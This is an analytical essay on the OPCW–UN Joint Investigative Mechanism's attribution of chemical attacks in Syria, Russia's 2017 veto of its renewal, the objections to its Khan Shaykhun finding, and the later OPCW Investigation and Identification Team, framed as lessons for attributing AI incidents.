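# The OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism and the Russian veto: lessons for AI incident attribution

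## What was the Joint Investigative Mechanism, and how did it decide who was responsible?

The OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) investigated who had carried out chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The United Nations ran it from 2015 to 2017 with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The JIM attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the armed group Islamic State. It closed after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. Attribution here means finding who was responsible for an act, as distinct from finding that the act took place. A serious AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. Investigators could face the same task after such an incident if the evidence pointed towards a powerful state or a company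 under its protection.

### The gap the Security Council had to fill

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack on a suburb of Damascus killed hundreds of civilians. The Security Council then demanded the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons (Associated Press, 2015, *UN unanimously approves resolution on Syria weapons*). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that year, and OPCW inspectors began verifying its declarations in November (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Chemical and biological security threats*).

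The attacks continued, many of them now with chlorine. Every side in Syria could get chlorine because it purifies water and has many industrial uses, but using it as a weapon still breaches the Convention. In spring 2014 a new OPCW team, the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), began to investigate. Its mandate, the legal authority that sets a body's task and time limit, allowed it to determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not to name who had used it.

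The village of Talmenes shows how odd this was. Residents told the FFM that a yellowish gas rose from the point of impact on 21 April 2014, and that a seven-year-old boy died almost at once without a visible injury. Across Talmenes and two other villages, 32 witnesses had seen or heard helicopters just before the attacks. According to *Syria* (2015), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, the FFM even noted that only the government had aircraft and that the attacks had hit only rebel-held areas, but the team could not go on to say who was responsible.

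Russia had argued that the Council could not blame Damascus, since only the OPCW could assess what had happened. Other members replied that the mandate of the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission barred it from assigning blame. Almost four months of negotiation followed, mostly between Russia and the United States. Security Council Report described a compromise in which the OPCW would determine whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, the new body would identify those responsible, and the Council would still decide how to respond. The text did not make sanctions automatic, and no Council member believed that a finding alone would persuade Russia to accept them.

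The Council adopted the resolution on 7 August 2015 by fifteen votes to none. The American and Russian ambassadors gave nearly the same reason for supporting it, according to the record of the session, the UN Security Council's *7501st meeting* (2015). Samantha Power said investigators "were not empowered to point the finger". Vitaly Churkin said the question of who had used chlorine remained open partly because no existing body had a mandate to answer it.

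### A body that could ask but not compel

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235* (2015) instructed the JIM to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the individuals, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. The JIM could investigate only incidents in which the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. IDSA's *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (from an Indian defence research institute) notes that this excluded the worst attack of the war, in August 2013, which a different UN investigation had confirmed. The JIM's mandate lasted one year and could be extended. The Council extended it briefly in autumn 2016, then renewed it on 17 November for another year.

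A head, a deputy for political matters and a deputy for investigations formed the Leadership Panel that ran the JIM. Virginia Gamba of Argentina led the first panel, and Edmond Mulet of Guatemala, a former UN peacekeeping official, took over in 2017. A UN summary, the *Fact Sheet OPCW* (2018), lists 23 staff in New York, The Hague and Damascus. The regular UN budget paid the salaries, and voluntary contributions covered technical needs. The JIM was not a court and could not make binding findings of criminal guilt.

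Resolution 2235 required the Syrian government and all other parties in Syria to give the JIM access to all relevant locations, people and materials. But the JIM could not enforce this, so it relied on people and states to volunteer information.

For example, the investigators repeatedly asked the Syrian government for its armed forces' flight records, but had received none by August 2016, when the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016) came out. In October the government commented on that report and mentioned that a national committee had reviewed flight plans from two of the airbases in question. It had earlier told the JIM that no such plans existed, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016). A year after those comments, the JIM still had not received the committee's results.

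### From a case file to a finding

Every case began with the FFM's conclusion that a chemical attack had happened or likely happened. The JIM took over the FFM's files "as is" and did not re-examine its sources or methods. This saved time, but any weakness in the FFM's work could carry over. IDSA counts 116 alleged incidents from 2014 and 2015 in the FFM's reports. That list was narrowed to 23, from which the JIM chose nine for full investigation based on severity, type of munition and the amount of material available.

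For each case, the investigators then listed the competing scenarios, including those that governments had put forward, and gathered evidence on all of them. They tried to establish the time, the weather, the point of impact, the munition, how it had arrived, the damage and the medical effects. For the two 2017 cases, they interviewed more than 30 witnesses beyond those the FFM had seen and reviewed 2,247 photographs and 1,284 video files, Mulet told the UN Security Council at its *8090th meeting* (2017).

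A large volume of material can mislead if much of it comes from one source. A news story, a witness and an activist's video may seem to confirm one another when all three go back to a single account, a problem investigators call circular reporting. This was a risk in Syria because most information on craters and munitions came from first responders, medical staff and monitoring groups with foreign support. The JIM found that people had moved bomb fragments before anyone documented them, and that some had apparently come from somewhere else. Some of the footage had been filmed in other places or on other days. So the investigators traced each important claim to its origin and counted it as corroborated only when independent sources agreed.

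Outside specialists did the technical work. Forensic institutes checked whether anyone had altered videos and established when and where they were filmed. Defence institutes studied craters and munitions, and laboratories from the OPCW's network did the chemical analysis.

The Leadership Panel then judged the file. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016) lays down three grades of evidence:

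- overwhelming, meaning "highly convincing evidence to support a finding";
- substantial, meaning "very solid evidence to support a finding";
- sufficient, meaning credible and reliable evidence that a party was involved.

The lowest grade was enough to name a responsible party. The panel attached no probabilities to the grades, and the wording does not clearly separate "very solid" from "highly convincing". The upper two grades hardly mattered in practice, because the panels described the information or evidence as "sufficient" in all six attributions.

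Many cases still fell short of that threshold. At Kafr Zita on 18 April 2014, for example, the Syrian air force had carried out air strikes, and neither side denied that chlorine was present. But someone had removed the remains of the munition, and the panel could not link them to a crater. It also could not tell whether the bomb had carried chlorine or had hit chlorine already on the ground, so it named nobody.

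In August 2016 the panel was satisfied that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a device in Qmenas on 16 March 2015, but did not know whether the device held chlorine or explosives. By October, after further work, it had concluded that the device held chlorine. Two witnesses close to the impact described a strong smell and trouble breathing, patients had reached hospital in clothes that smelled of chlorine, and satellite pictures showed a patch of unhealthy vegetation at the spot.

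In the chlorine cases, the panel also had to consider who could have flown a helicopter, because a barrel bomb of the kind at issue weighed an estimated 350 to 400 kilograms and needed one to drop it. Rebels had captured an airbase with 15 helicopters, nine in working order by the government's account. The panel reasoned that helicopters need spare parts and skilled maintenance, and that Syrian air defences would very likely have detected or destroyed any that took off in the west of the country. It found no evidence that an armed group had flown one at the times and places in question, so the government was the only remaining suspect.

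### Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017

The JIM's best-known case concerned the nerve agent sarin. Making sarin is far harder than obtaining chlorine. Between 6.30 and 7 a.m. on 4 April 2017, sarin spread through Khan Shaykhun, a town of about 16,000 people in Idlib province. Armed opposition groups held the town. The FFM identified about 100 dead and at least 200 survivors of acute poisoning. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) sets out the evidence in its second annex.

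The investigators started with eight scenarios, but by the end most of the material concerned three: an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb, someone had set off a sarin device on the ground to frame the government, or a conventional air strike had hit a store of chemicals.

Neither of the two proposed sites for a chemical store fit the evidence. The first was a supposed depot that the Syrian government said was struck at around noon, hours after the poisoning. It appeared to be a medical site where rescuers had treated victims that morning. The second was a house that an armed group had reportedly taken over. It had bomb damage, but samples that the Syrian government itself took there contained no sarin.

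Both remaining scenarios placed the release at the same crater in a road in the north of the town, so the investigators had to determine what had made it. A satellite image from 3 April shows no crater. A forensic institute dated video and photographs of the crater to between 8.04 and 9.17 the next morning. They show that it was about a metre and a half wide, with a piece of bent metal sticking out.

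Two witnesses had also filmed the town from different angles between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m. Forensic institutes found no sign of manipulation and heard an aircraft and an explosion on both recordings. The videos are good evidence of an air raid that morning, but nobody filmed the sarin bomb. They show four plumes, none of which rose from the crater, and the nearest three were about 320 metres from it.

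The Syrian government held that a charge of up to 10 kilograms, placed on the road beside a 25-litre container of sarin, had made the crater. Three institutes and two independent explosives experts examined the images and thought a ground device unlikely, though they could not completely exclude one. They found that a charge big enough to make the crater would have done much more damage around it, yet a metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant holes. The bent metal had also gone too deep into the ground for a charge on the road, and its size matched the casing of an aerial bomb 300 to 500 millimetres across.

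The argument from the quantity of sarin is weaker. Sarin was reportedly still present at the crater ten days later, which the panel took as a sign of a large release and therefore of a bomb. By the JIM's figures, a bomb holding 150 to 250 litres would leave 10 to 15 per cent of its load on the ground, or 15 to 37.5 litres. The ground device, with 25 litres, would leave less than the lower figure only if it threw more than 10 litres into the air.

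The aircraft data came from parties with an interest in the outcome. All the accounts placed Syrian aircraft near the town and differed only in how near. France and the United States published information that a Syrian Su-22 bomber had taken off from the Sha'irat airbase and flown over the town at 6.37 and 6.46 a.m. Another flight map that the JIM obtained showed an aircraft no closer than about five kilometres. Syria's own logbooks recorded two missions at the relevant time against targets 8 and 18 kilometres away, and one of the pilots told investigators he had stayed at least seven kilometres from the town. A weapons expert advised that a bomb released at such distances could still hit the town, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and course.

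#### Matching the sarin to a stockpile

The chemistry was the most original part of the investigation. The sarin at Khan Shaykhun was binary, meaning it is made by combining two main ingredients: isopropanol, a common alcohol, and methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), which has to come from a chemical plant. Each step of the synthesis leaves small amounts of by-products, which pass into the next step and sometimes react there to form new ones. The impurities in a finished batch are therefore a partial record of its ingredients and how it was made.

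The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's DF when it removed the stockpile in 2014, so a laboratory could compare them with samples from Khan Shaykhun. All five stockpile samples and the Khan Shaykhun samples contained an impurity that the seventh report calls phosphorus hexafluoride. Experiments showed that this impurity forms when the manufacturer makes DF with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous and corrosive gas. Neither another common production method nor long storage creates it, and distillation does not remove it.

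Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made sarin from DF with this contaminant, two more families of by-products appeared, and the Khan Shaykhun samples contained both. Mulet told the UN Security Council that this combination would be very hard to copy, even for someone who knew the recipe. He added that the samples had come from both the Syrian government and non-governmental organisations, which makes tampering by one side a poor explanation.

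The panel concluded that the DF had very likely come from Syria's own production. It noted that this did not establish who had released the sarin. An armed group could in principle have stolen some DF. The chemical evidence therefore had to be considered together with the evidence about the crater and the aircraft. Anyone staging the attack would have had to obtain government DF, turn it into sarin and imitate the impact of a bomb, on a morning when Syrian aircraft happened to be close by.

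#### What remained unknown

The JIM's evidence had gaps. It could not establish what type of aircraft had dropped the bomb or whether it had flown from Sha'irat, and it identified no individual in the Syrian government or armed forces. Its investigators never went to Khan Shaykhun, which was then controlled by the Nusrah Front, a group on the UN's terrorism list. In any case, someone had filled the crater with concrete. There was no documented chain of custody for fragments from the crater, including a filler cap of a type reportedly found only on Syrian chemical bombs. Hospital records showed that 57 patients were admitted before the attack, and the JIM did not investigate why. It acknowledged that this could reflect chaotic record-keeping or, conceivably, staging.

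The panel decided that none of these irregularities undermined the main findings and said it was "confident" that the Syrian Arab Republic was responsible. Syria and Russia rejected this conclusion. The case is circumstantial, but it is strong because it combines very different kinds of evidence. It is stronger against the state than against any individual within it.

### The six attributions

The same report attributed a smaller attack to Islamic State. Mortar shells containing sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, had hit the village of Umm Hawsh and injured two women. Two forces were within the shells' two-kilometre range, and the shells' path traced back towards Islamic State's positions. The report's two attributions, added to the four from 2016, brought the total to six. The mechanism did not name a culprit in five other cases from the first round: two at Kafr Zita, two at Al-Tamanah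 and one at Binnish.

| Place | Date | Chemical and means of delivery | Party held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine or similar, from a helicopter | Syrian government |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine or similar, from a helicopter | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine or similar, from a helicopter | Syrian government |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard, artillery shells | Islamic State |
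| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard, mortar shells | Islamic State |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin, aerial bomb | Syrian government |

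## How did Russia's veto end the mechanism, and were its objections sound?

By late October 2017 the JIM had blamed the Syrian government for three attacks and was about to blame it for a fourth. Its mandate had three and a half weeks left, and only a new Security Council resolution could extend it. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A substantive resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members are in favour. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the resolution. The most powerful states would not have joined the UN without the veto (Security Council Report, 2015). It does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to adjourn a meeting.

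### How Russia's consent wore away

From the beginning, Russia and China wanted the JIM to look harder at terrorist groups, and in April 2016 they circulated a draft resolution on the subject that never came to a vote. The dispute became serious later that year, when the JIM first blamed the Syrian government. According to Security Council Report's *The Demise of the JIM* (2017), Russia called the conclusions unsubstantiated. It also argued that they could not be definitive, or support legal decisions on accountability, until the Syrian government had finished its own investigations, a condition that would have let the accused government decide when the findings took effect.

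The renewal that autumn was therefore difficult. The resolution that finally extended the JIM for another year encouraged it to consult the Council's sanctions committee on Al-Qaida and Islamic State, and to ask states in the region how armed groups were involved in chemical attacks. The JIM could hardly plan or hire during the talks. Uruguay's ambassador later said that many experienced staff had left and that the JIM had been unable to operate for six months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

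On 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution by the United States, Britain and France that would have imposed sanctions on the perpetrators the JIM had identified. At this point Russia still accepted a body that investigated Syria, but it opposed penalizing Syria for the findings.

The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun followed on 4 April. Two days later the Council's ten elected members offered a compromise text, which China praised, but that evening the United States struck Syria's Sha'irat airbase with missiles. On 12 April Russia vetoed a Western text that condemned the attack and stressed Syria's duty to hand over information on its air operations. According to *Russia attempts to block the investigation into the chemical attack in Syria* (2017), published by the Warsaw research centre OSW, Russia objected that the OPCW was already investigating and that the text assumed Syrian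 guilt. Even so, in July the Russian Federation (2017) told the OPCW's Executive Council that the culprits should be identified and punished, and that the JIM existed for this purpose.

### The vote before the report

The United States put a one-year renewal to the vote on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out. It wanted members to decide whether to keep the JIM before they knew whom it blamed, so that renewal would not depend on its conclusions. An early decision would also spare the staff another autumn of uncertainty.

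Russia instead wanted to read and discuss the report before extending the mandate. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, moved to adjourn until 7 November, but the motion won only four votes, with eight against and three abstentions. He then vetoed the renewal.

Russia's request was reasonable in itself, since it is normal to read an investigator's work before renewing the mandate, and ten days of the mandate would have remained after 7 November. China thought the Council should have accommodated members who wanted more consultation. Ethiopia voted for the renewal but warned that its vote did not endorse the report in advance.

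The American plan also depended on countries not knowing whom the mechanism would blame, when they could largely guess. Human Rights Watch (2017) pointed out that a UN commission of inquiry had already found the Syrian government most likely responsible. Russia had also made up its mind. Before the November vote, its diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov told the news agency TASS that local militants had staged the attack.

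### The last votes

Russia and the United States circulated rival drafts on 2 November. The first American draft described the JIM's evidence as sufficient, credible and reliable, while the Russian draft set out objections to the JIM's methods. The United States then adopted some Russian wording, but refused any that it thought would discredit the JIM's earlier work or its staff. Its ambassador, Nikki Haley, complained that Russia never proposed any edits to the American text. Nebenzia maintained that Russia had taken part in all the consultations in good faith.

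| Date (2017) | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | US text, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | US text, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Russian-drafted text, one year | 4 | 7 | 4 | Fewer than nine votes |
| 17 November | Japanese text, 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

Bolivia joined Russia in voting against all three of the vetoed texts. It also tabled the Russian draft on 16 November after Russia had withdrawn it, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. Only Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia supported that draft. Nebenzia said the next day that three permanent members had "effectively vetoed" it, but it would have failed without a veto. Even if all four abstaining members had voted in favour, it would have had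 only eight of the nine votes it needed.

Japan's proposal was the best test of what Russia wanted. It would have extended the JIM for 30 days while the UN Secretary-General, with the OPCW, proposed changes to its structure and methods that reflected members' views. Haley said this provision was almost identical to one in Russia's draft. Egypt had abstained on both texts the day before, but voted for Japan's proposal because it wanted better methods, including visits to attack sites.

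Nebenzia argued in the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017) that no extension was possible until the Council had fixed the JIM's fundamental shortcomings, and that members' views were too far apart for any proposal to reflect them all. But a month's extension would have committed Russia to very little. By rejecting it, Russia also rejected a review of the methods it had criticised.

Members met again that evening. Italy, as Council president, drafted a letter asking the Secretary-General to keep the JIM's staff and administrative arrangements in place until 31 December. Sweden and Uruguay circulated a draft one-year renewal with added language on investigative standards. Russia opposed both, and the mandate ended at midnight. Security Council Report records that some members doubted whether Russia had seriously wanted to keep the JIM, since it had rushed its own drafts towards a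 vote without negotiating them.

### Were the objections sound?

A state with a political motive can still be right about the evidence. Russia and Syria set out their objections at length on 7 November, when the JIM's head, Edmond Mulet, presented the Khan Shaykhun report to the UN Security Council. Mulet spoke before his critics and did not respond to them before the meeting closed, so the JIM's replies have to be taken from his briefing and the report. The most detailed case for Russia is in the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism*, a 2018 essay by Anton Utkin, a chemist and former UN weapons inspector in Iraq.

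Russia's delegate, Safronkov, objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and asked how a court would view investigators who had never seen the crime scene. He said the UN's security department had already reached an access agreement with the groups that controlled the area. Mulet replied that the department had warned of shelling, repeated air strikes and risks that would remain even with such an agreement. The panel added that the crater was no longer intact and that a visit could endanger witnesses.

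The lack of a visit was a real loss, but much of that loss had occurred before the JIM began. The FFM did not report until the end of June, almost three months after the attack. A visit in October would probably have yielded little. Syria's own investigation had confirmed the presence of sarin, so that was not in dispute.

The JIM visited the Sha'irat airbase, from which, according to the United States, the aircraft had taken off, but took no samples there. Its team checked logbooks, interviewed personnel and photographed munitions. Safronkov said the experts had been equipped and ready to take samples. Mulet answered that the base covered about ten square kilometres and that the team would have had little chance of finding traces of a single chemical bomb.

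His answer explains why a clean result would have been almost no evidence of Syria's innocence. Suppose the chance of finding sarin was one in twenty even if the bomb had come from the base. A clean result would then be 95 per cent as likely if Syria was guilty as if it was innocent. A positive result, however, would have been strong evidence of its guilt, and the experts were already at the base, so the panel should have taken the samples. But the omission hardly harmed Syria, since only a positive result could have made much difference.

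**Chain of custody.** Russia objected that the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission had received its samples in a third country and could not be sure where they came from. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism conceded that this made the bomb fragments weaker evidence. Utkin correctly noted that it still relied on one of them, the filler cap, and the case is sounder without it. The sarin samples are stronger evidence because the Syrian government supplied some of them itself.

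Utkin also argued that these markers identify a method of production, not a country. This is a fair criticism of the chemical evidence, because the panel only "believed" the markers to be unique, and its report describes no comparison with another producer's chemicals. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, made a less helpful argument. He said first that any specialised Western laboratory could make the ingredient, then that only Syrian scientists could. He also said that the Americans might have kept some of the Syrian stockpile they destroyed. By suggesting this, he conceded that the sarin matched Syria's stock.

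**Credibility of sources.** Safronkov complained that most of the FFM's material came from the opposition and from groups such as the White Helmets, a rescue service in rebel-held areas that Russia accuses of links to the Nusrah Front. The JIM's defence was its rule on independent corroboration. The Syrian logbooks, satellite images and government samples did not depend on the White Helmets.

Utkin's criticism of the two videos of the air raid is more precise. A forensic institute can show that nobody edited a video, but the recorded time can still be wrong because a phone's user can change its clock. The JIM published the times its experts established without explaining their method, so outsiders cannot check them. But Utkin is wrong that no witness reported seeing an aircraft. The JIM's annex refers to several who saw or heard one, and to one who heard explosions and said no aircraft was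 flying.

The strongest technical objection concerns the bombing run. An unguided bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed as it falls. Utkin puts the greatest height from which a Su-22 can aim at 4,000 metres. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released from there at 800 kilometres an hour falls for about 29 seconds and travels some 6.3 kilometres forward. So an aircraft five kilometres away could have hit the town, but only if it was flying towards it. According to Utkin, the flight map that the United States published shows the aircraft passing alongside the town when it came that close.

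The JIM's weapons expert had thought a hit possible, but the panel published no calculation for the flight path in question. The objection therefore weakens the case against a particular aircraft on that path, but it does not clear the Syrian air force, because accounts of the flight path conflicted and the panel had not claimed to know which aircraft dropped the bomb.

Russia and the JIM drew opposite conclusions from the same photographs of the crater. Safronkov said that its edges did not turn outwards, and that this proved the munition had exploded while lying on the road. One of the JIM's experts took the lack of a raised rim as evidence against a charge on the road. Utkin added that nobody had found the bomb's tail, which usually survives, and that the experts were judging a crater someone had already disturbed. The missing tail is a gap in the evidence. As for the disturbance, the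 institute that noticed it still saw signs that a heavy object had struck at high speed.

**Irregularities in the records.** Of the 247 patients whose records the JIM had, 57 were registered at hospitals before the attack. Utkin adds 52 whom more distant hospitals registered at 7 a.m., implausibly early, and counts 109 doubtful records, or 44 per cent. The JIM's wording suggests that ten of those 52 were already among the 57, which would make the total 99, or 40 per cent. Either figure is too high to ignore, and the panel's admission that it "did not investigate" is the weakest answer in the report. If the recorded times were right, the poisoning began before the air raid. But many are round figures, such as 6.00, 6.20 and 7.00, which would fit estimates that busy staff wrote down later.

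Another, less troubling irregularity was that one patient's blood tested negative for sarin while the urine tested positive, a combination that medical experts called impossible. The JIM attributed this to probable contamination of the sample, but Ja'afari wrongly told the Council that it had used the result as proof of sarin.

Ja'afari also counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely" in the report. The count proves little, because careful experts hedge. The more serious problem is that the panel dropped some of the hedges from its conclusions. The experts had not completely excluded a ground device, but the panel stated without qualification in its list of findings that a bomb made the crater.

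These objections make the finding less certain than the panel's word "confident" implied, but they do not overturn it. None of them supports a rival explanation that fits the evidence as well, and the panel had claimed only its lowest grade, "sufficient". Such doubts also did not have to lead to a veto. Kazakhstan found the evidence of Syrian air force involvement "not thoroughly convincing", and Ethiopia could not see how the JIM could consider its work complete, but both wanted the mandate renewed so that the investigation could continue.

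### Why an expiring mandate favours the objector

Russia could end the JIM on its own because the mechanism's mandate would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, and any permanent member could veto a renewal.

If the JIM's mandate had been open-ended, the same voting rule would have protected it. Russia would have had to propose a resolution to end it, win nine votes and avoid a veto by the United States, Britain or France. Russia's own draft in November won four votes. International lawyers use the term "reverse veto" for a single permanent member's power to keep something the Council created without an end date going by blocking any resolution to end it.

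An end date also gives an objector influence long before the final vote. In 2016 the Council renewed the JIM's mandate, but the delay alone disrupted the JIM's work, and Russia and China gained some of the wording they wanted. In 2017 the report on Khan Shaykhun appeared three weeks before the mandate was due to expire, so the state that most disliked the finding could respond at once by ending the mandate.

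Even so, end dates are useful because they force a review and let the Council drop a body that works badly. They can also make a body easier to create, because a state that expects an investigation of its ally has little reason to accept one it can never close. Russia might well have vetoed an open-ended JIM in 2015, in which case there would have been no findings at all.

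## What happened to attribution and accountability after the veto?

After the JIM closed in November 2017, a UN human rights commission could still blame a party for a chemical attack in Syria, but it lacked the JIM's investigative capacity and political standing. Governments that wanted more tried to bypass the Security Council by forming their own coalition and by holding a majority vote in the OPCW. The vote restored attribution within eight months. Accountability, meaning consequences for those found responsible, has come much more slowly.

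### A coalition with a sanctions list

In January 2018 France launched the International Partnership Against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons. Its 25 members agreed to share information on perpetrators, strengthen sanctions and help other states prosecute. They also published a single list of the people and companies that Canada, the European Union, France, Britain or the United States had sanctioned over chemical weapons.

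Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence programme at George Mason University, assessed the partnership that March in War on the Rocks' *#NoImpunity*. He thought exporters could use the list to check in one place whether a customer was a front for Syria's weapons laboratory. He also thought prosecutors might one day request the evidence on each name, since governments review their evidence before they sanction anyone. But he called most of the sanctions "largely symbolic", since few of the people on the list had assets in the countries that imposed them or wanted to travel there.

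Koblentz expected the partnership to be least successful at deterring attacks. The Syrian government believed it was fighting for survival, while the countries threatening it had strong but not vital interests. Individual officers and chemists also feared the fall of the government far more than a travel ban. Five weeks after his essay appeared, a helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma, killing 43 people.

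Koblentz therefore saw naming perpetrators as a step towards punishing them, not a substitute for it. He later argued that punishment has to follow because victims are owed justice, and because others will be deterred only if they see investigators identify perpetrators and courts or governments punish them. Syria offers little evidence about deterrence because so few people have been punished.

He was too pessimistic in writing that Russia had "foreclosed the use of existing international mechanisms" for holding the Syrian government accountable, since the OPCW's members used one less than four months later.

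### The vote of 27 June 2018

Every state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention has one vote in the OPCW's highest body, the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If members cannot agree, the chair defers the decision for 24 hours to seek a compromise, after which a two-thirds majority is enough, as The Trench, a disarmament research site, explains. Abstentions do not count, and no state has a veto.

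Britain submitted a draft with the support of 30 other countries. It passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI. It needed two-thirds of the 106 votes cast, or 71. If abstentions had counted as votes, it would have needed 88 and failed.

In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the Conference told the organisation's permanent staff to set up arrangements for identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The arrangements covered cases where the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the JIM had not issued a report. The staff created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019.

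The new mandate had no end date, so its opponents now needed a majority to stop it. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that in November 2018 a Russian-backed attempt to curb the new powers lost 82 votes to 30. Russia and its allies also challenged the OPCW's budget, which usually passes by consensus, but members could also adopt it by a vote.

Russia objected that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, and that this power belonged to the Security Council. The convention can be amended only if no state votes against the change, so Russia could have blocked attribution if it required an amendment. The Conference treated its 2018 decision as a way of carrying out the existing text, citing its duty under Article VIII to oversee the convention and review compliance. The convention's rules on investigating alleged use already require inspectors to report anything that might reveal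 the origin of a chemical weapon, and the decision uses the same idea.

The Conference had the better argument, partly because it gave the IIT so little legal power. The IIT establishes facts but cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. The argument's weak point is the word "origin", because knowing where a weapon came from does not establish who used it, as the JIM had acknowledged in the Khan Shaykhun case.

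India voted against the draft because of "incomplete consultations", according to Scroll.in's *India condemns use of chemical weapons but votes against decision*. The complaint had some basis, since Britain had submitted its revised text only four days before the session. The 82 votes in favour were a majority of those cast but came from only about 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members, whereas the vote to create the JIM had been unanimous.

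### What the new team found

The IIT initially chose nine incidents to investigate. By January 2026 it had attributed six of them and a tenth that it added later. The three it had not attributed are alleged chlorine attacks from April 2014: two at Al-Tamanah, and one at Kafr Zita on 18 April that the JIM had also failed to resolve.

| Place | Date of attack | Chemical and means of delivery | Party held responsible | IIT report |
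|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | 24 March 2017 | Sarin, aerial bomb | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Ltamenah | 25 March 2017 | Chlorine, cylinder from a helicopter | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | Sarin, aerial bomb | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine, cylinder from a helicopter | Syrian air force | April 2021 |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine, cylinders from a helicopter | Syrian air force | January 2023 |
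| Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard, artillery shells | Islamic State | February 2024 |
| Kafr Zita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine, cylinder from a helicopter | Syrian air force | January 2026 |

The Ltamenah findings bear on the JIM's most disputed case, the attack on nearby Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW (2020) concluded that a Su-22 from the Sha'irat airbase dropped a sarin bomb in Ltamenah on 24 March 2017, eleven days before that attack. France and the United States had named the same aircraft type and base in the Khan Shaykhun case. The findings do not prove who bombed Khan Shaykhun, but they make it harder to believe that the attack there was staged.

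The OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report in January. It concerns a chlorine cylinder that landed near a hospital in Kafr Zita, injuring 35 named people and killing no one. The FFM had received the cylinder in April 2017 and the OPCW had kept it on its own premises since then, so investigators could test the weapon, whereas the JIM had nothing comparable from Khan Shaykhun.

The tests examined whether someone had planted the cylinder. Rust on its neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust on its body, which fits liquid chlorine pouring out of the top. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the paint was 21 times as concentrated at the neck. Chlorine gas also strips the zinc out of brass and leaves a red-brown surface, which corrosion later covers. Photographs from about 15 hours after the attack show that colour on the valve. From this, the team inferred that nobody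 had reused a cylinder from an earlier attack.

The team then worked out how the cylinder had arrived. The dents matched an almost vertical impact at 120 metres per second, too fast for anyone to have thrown it from the valley's edge. More than 40,000 simulated drops left three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or a plane below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and none described the flight path that a plane would have needed. The team ruled out 12 of the 13 airbases within range, leaving only Hama, which the Syrian government held.

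This is a stronger physical case than any the JIM assembled, but it took far longer. The FFM did not report on the attack until January 2022. The IIT opened its investigation in March 2024 and reported its findings more than nine years after the attack. By then some witnesses had trouble recalling details. Like the JIM, the IIT never visited the site and could not compel anyone to give evidence. It used a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is common among international inquiries but lower than a criminal court would require.

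The IIT came closer than the JIM to identifying the people involved. It concluded that the helicopter was operating under the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army formation, and named their commander, though the OPCW blacked out the names in the published version. It learned that the high command had given field commanders the authority to use chlorine, and that the head of air force intelligence passed on their requests. But it could not establish who had ordered this attack, which is what a prosecutor would most need to know.

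The team could say even less about Russia. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the sky over Kafr Zita that evening, and Russia was working closely with the Tiger Forces. The team reported that it had obtained no information that any other state was involved. This describes its evidence fairly, but a body that depends on volunteered information is unlikely to learn much that a great power wants to hide.

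### From findings to consequences

The OPCW acted on the first IIT report within three months. In July 2020 its Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions connected with the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any chemical weapons it still had, and correct the declaration it made when it joined the convention. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and all its obligations remained in force.

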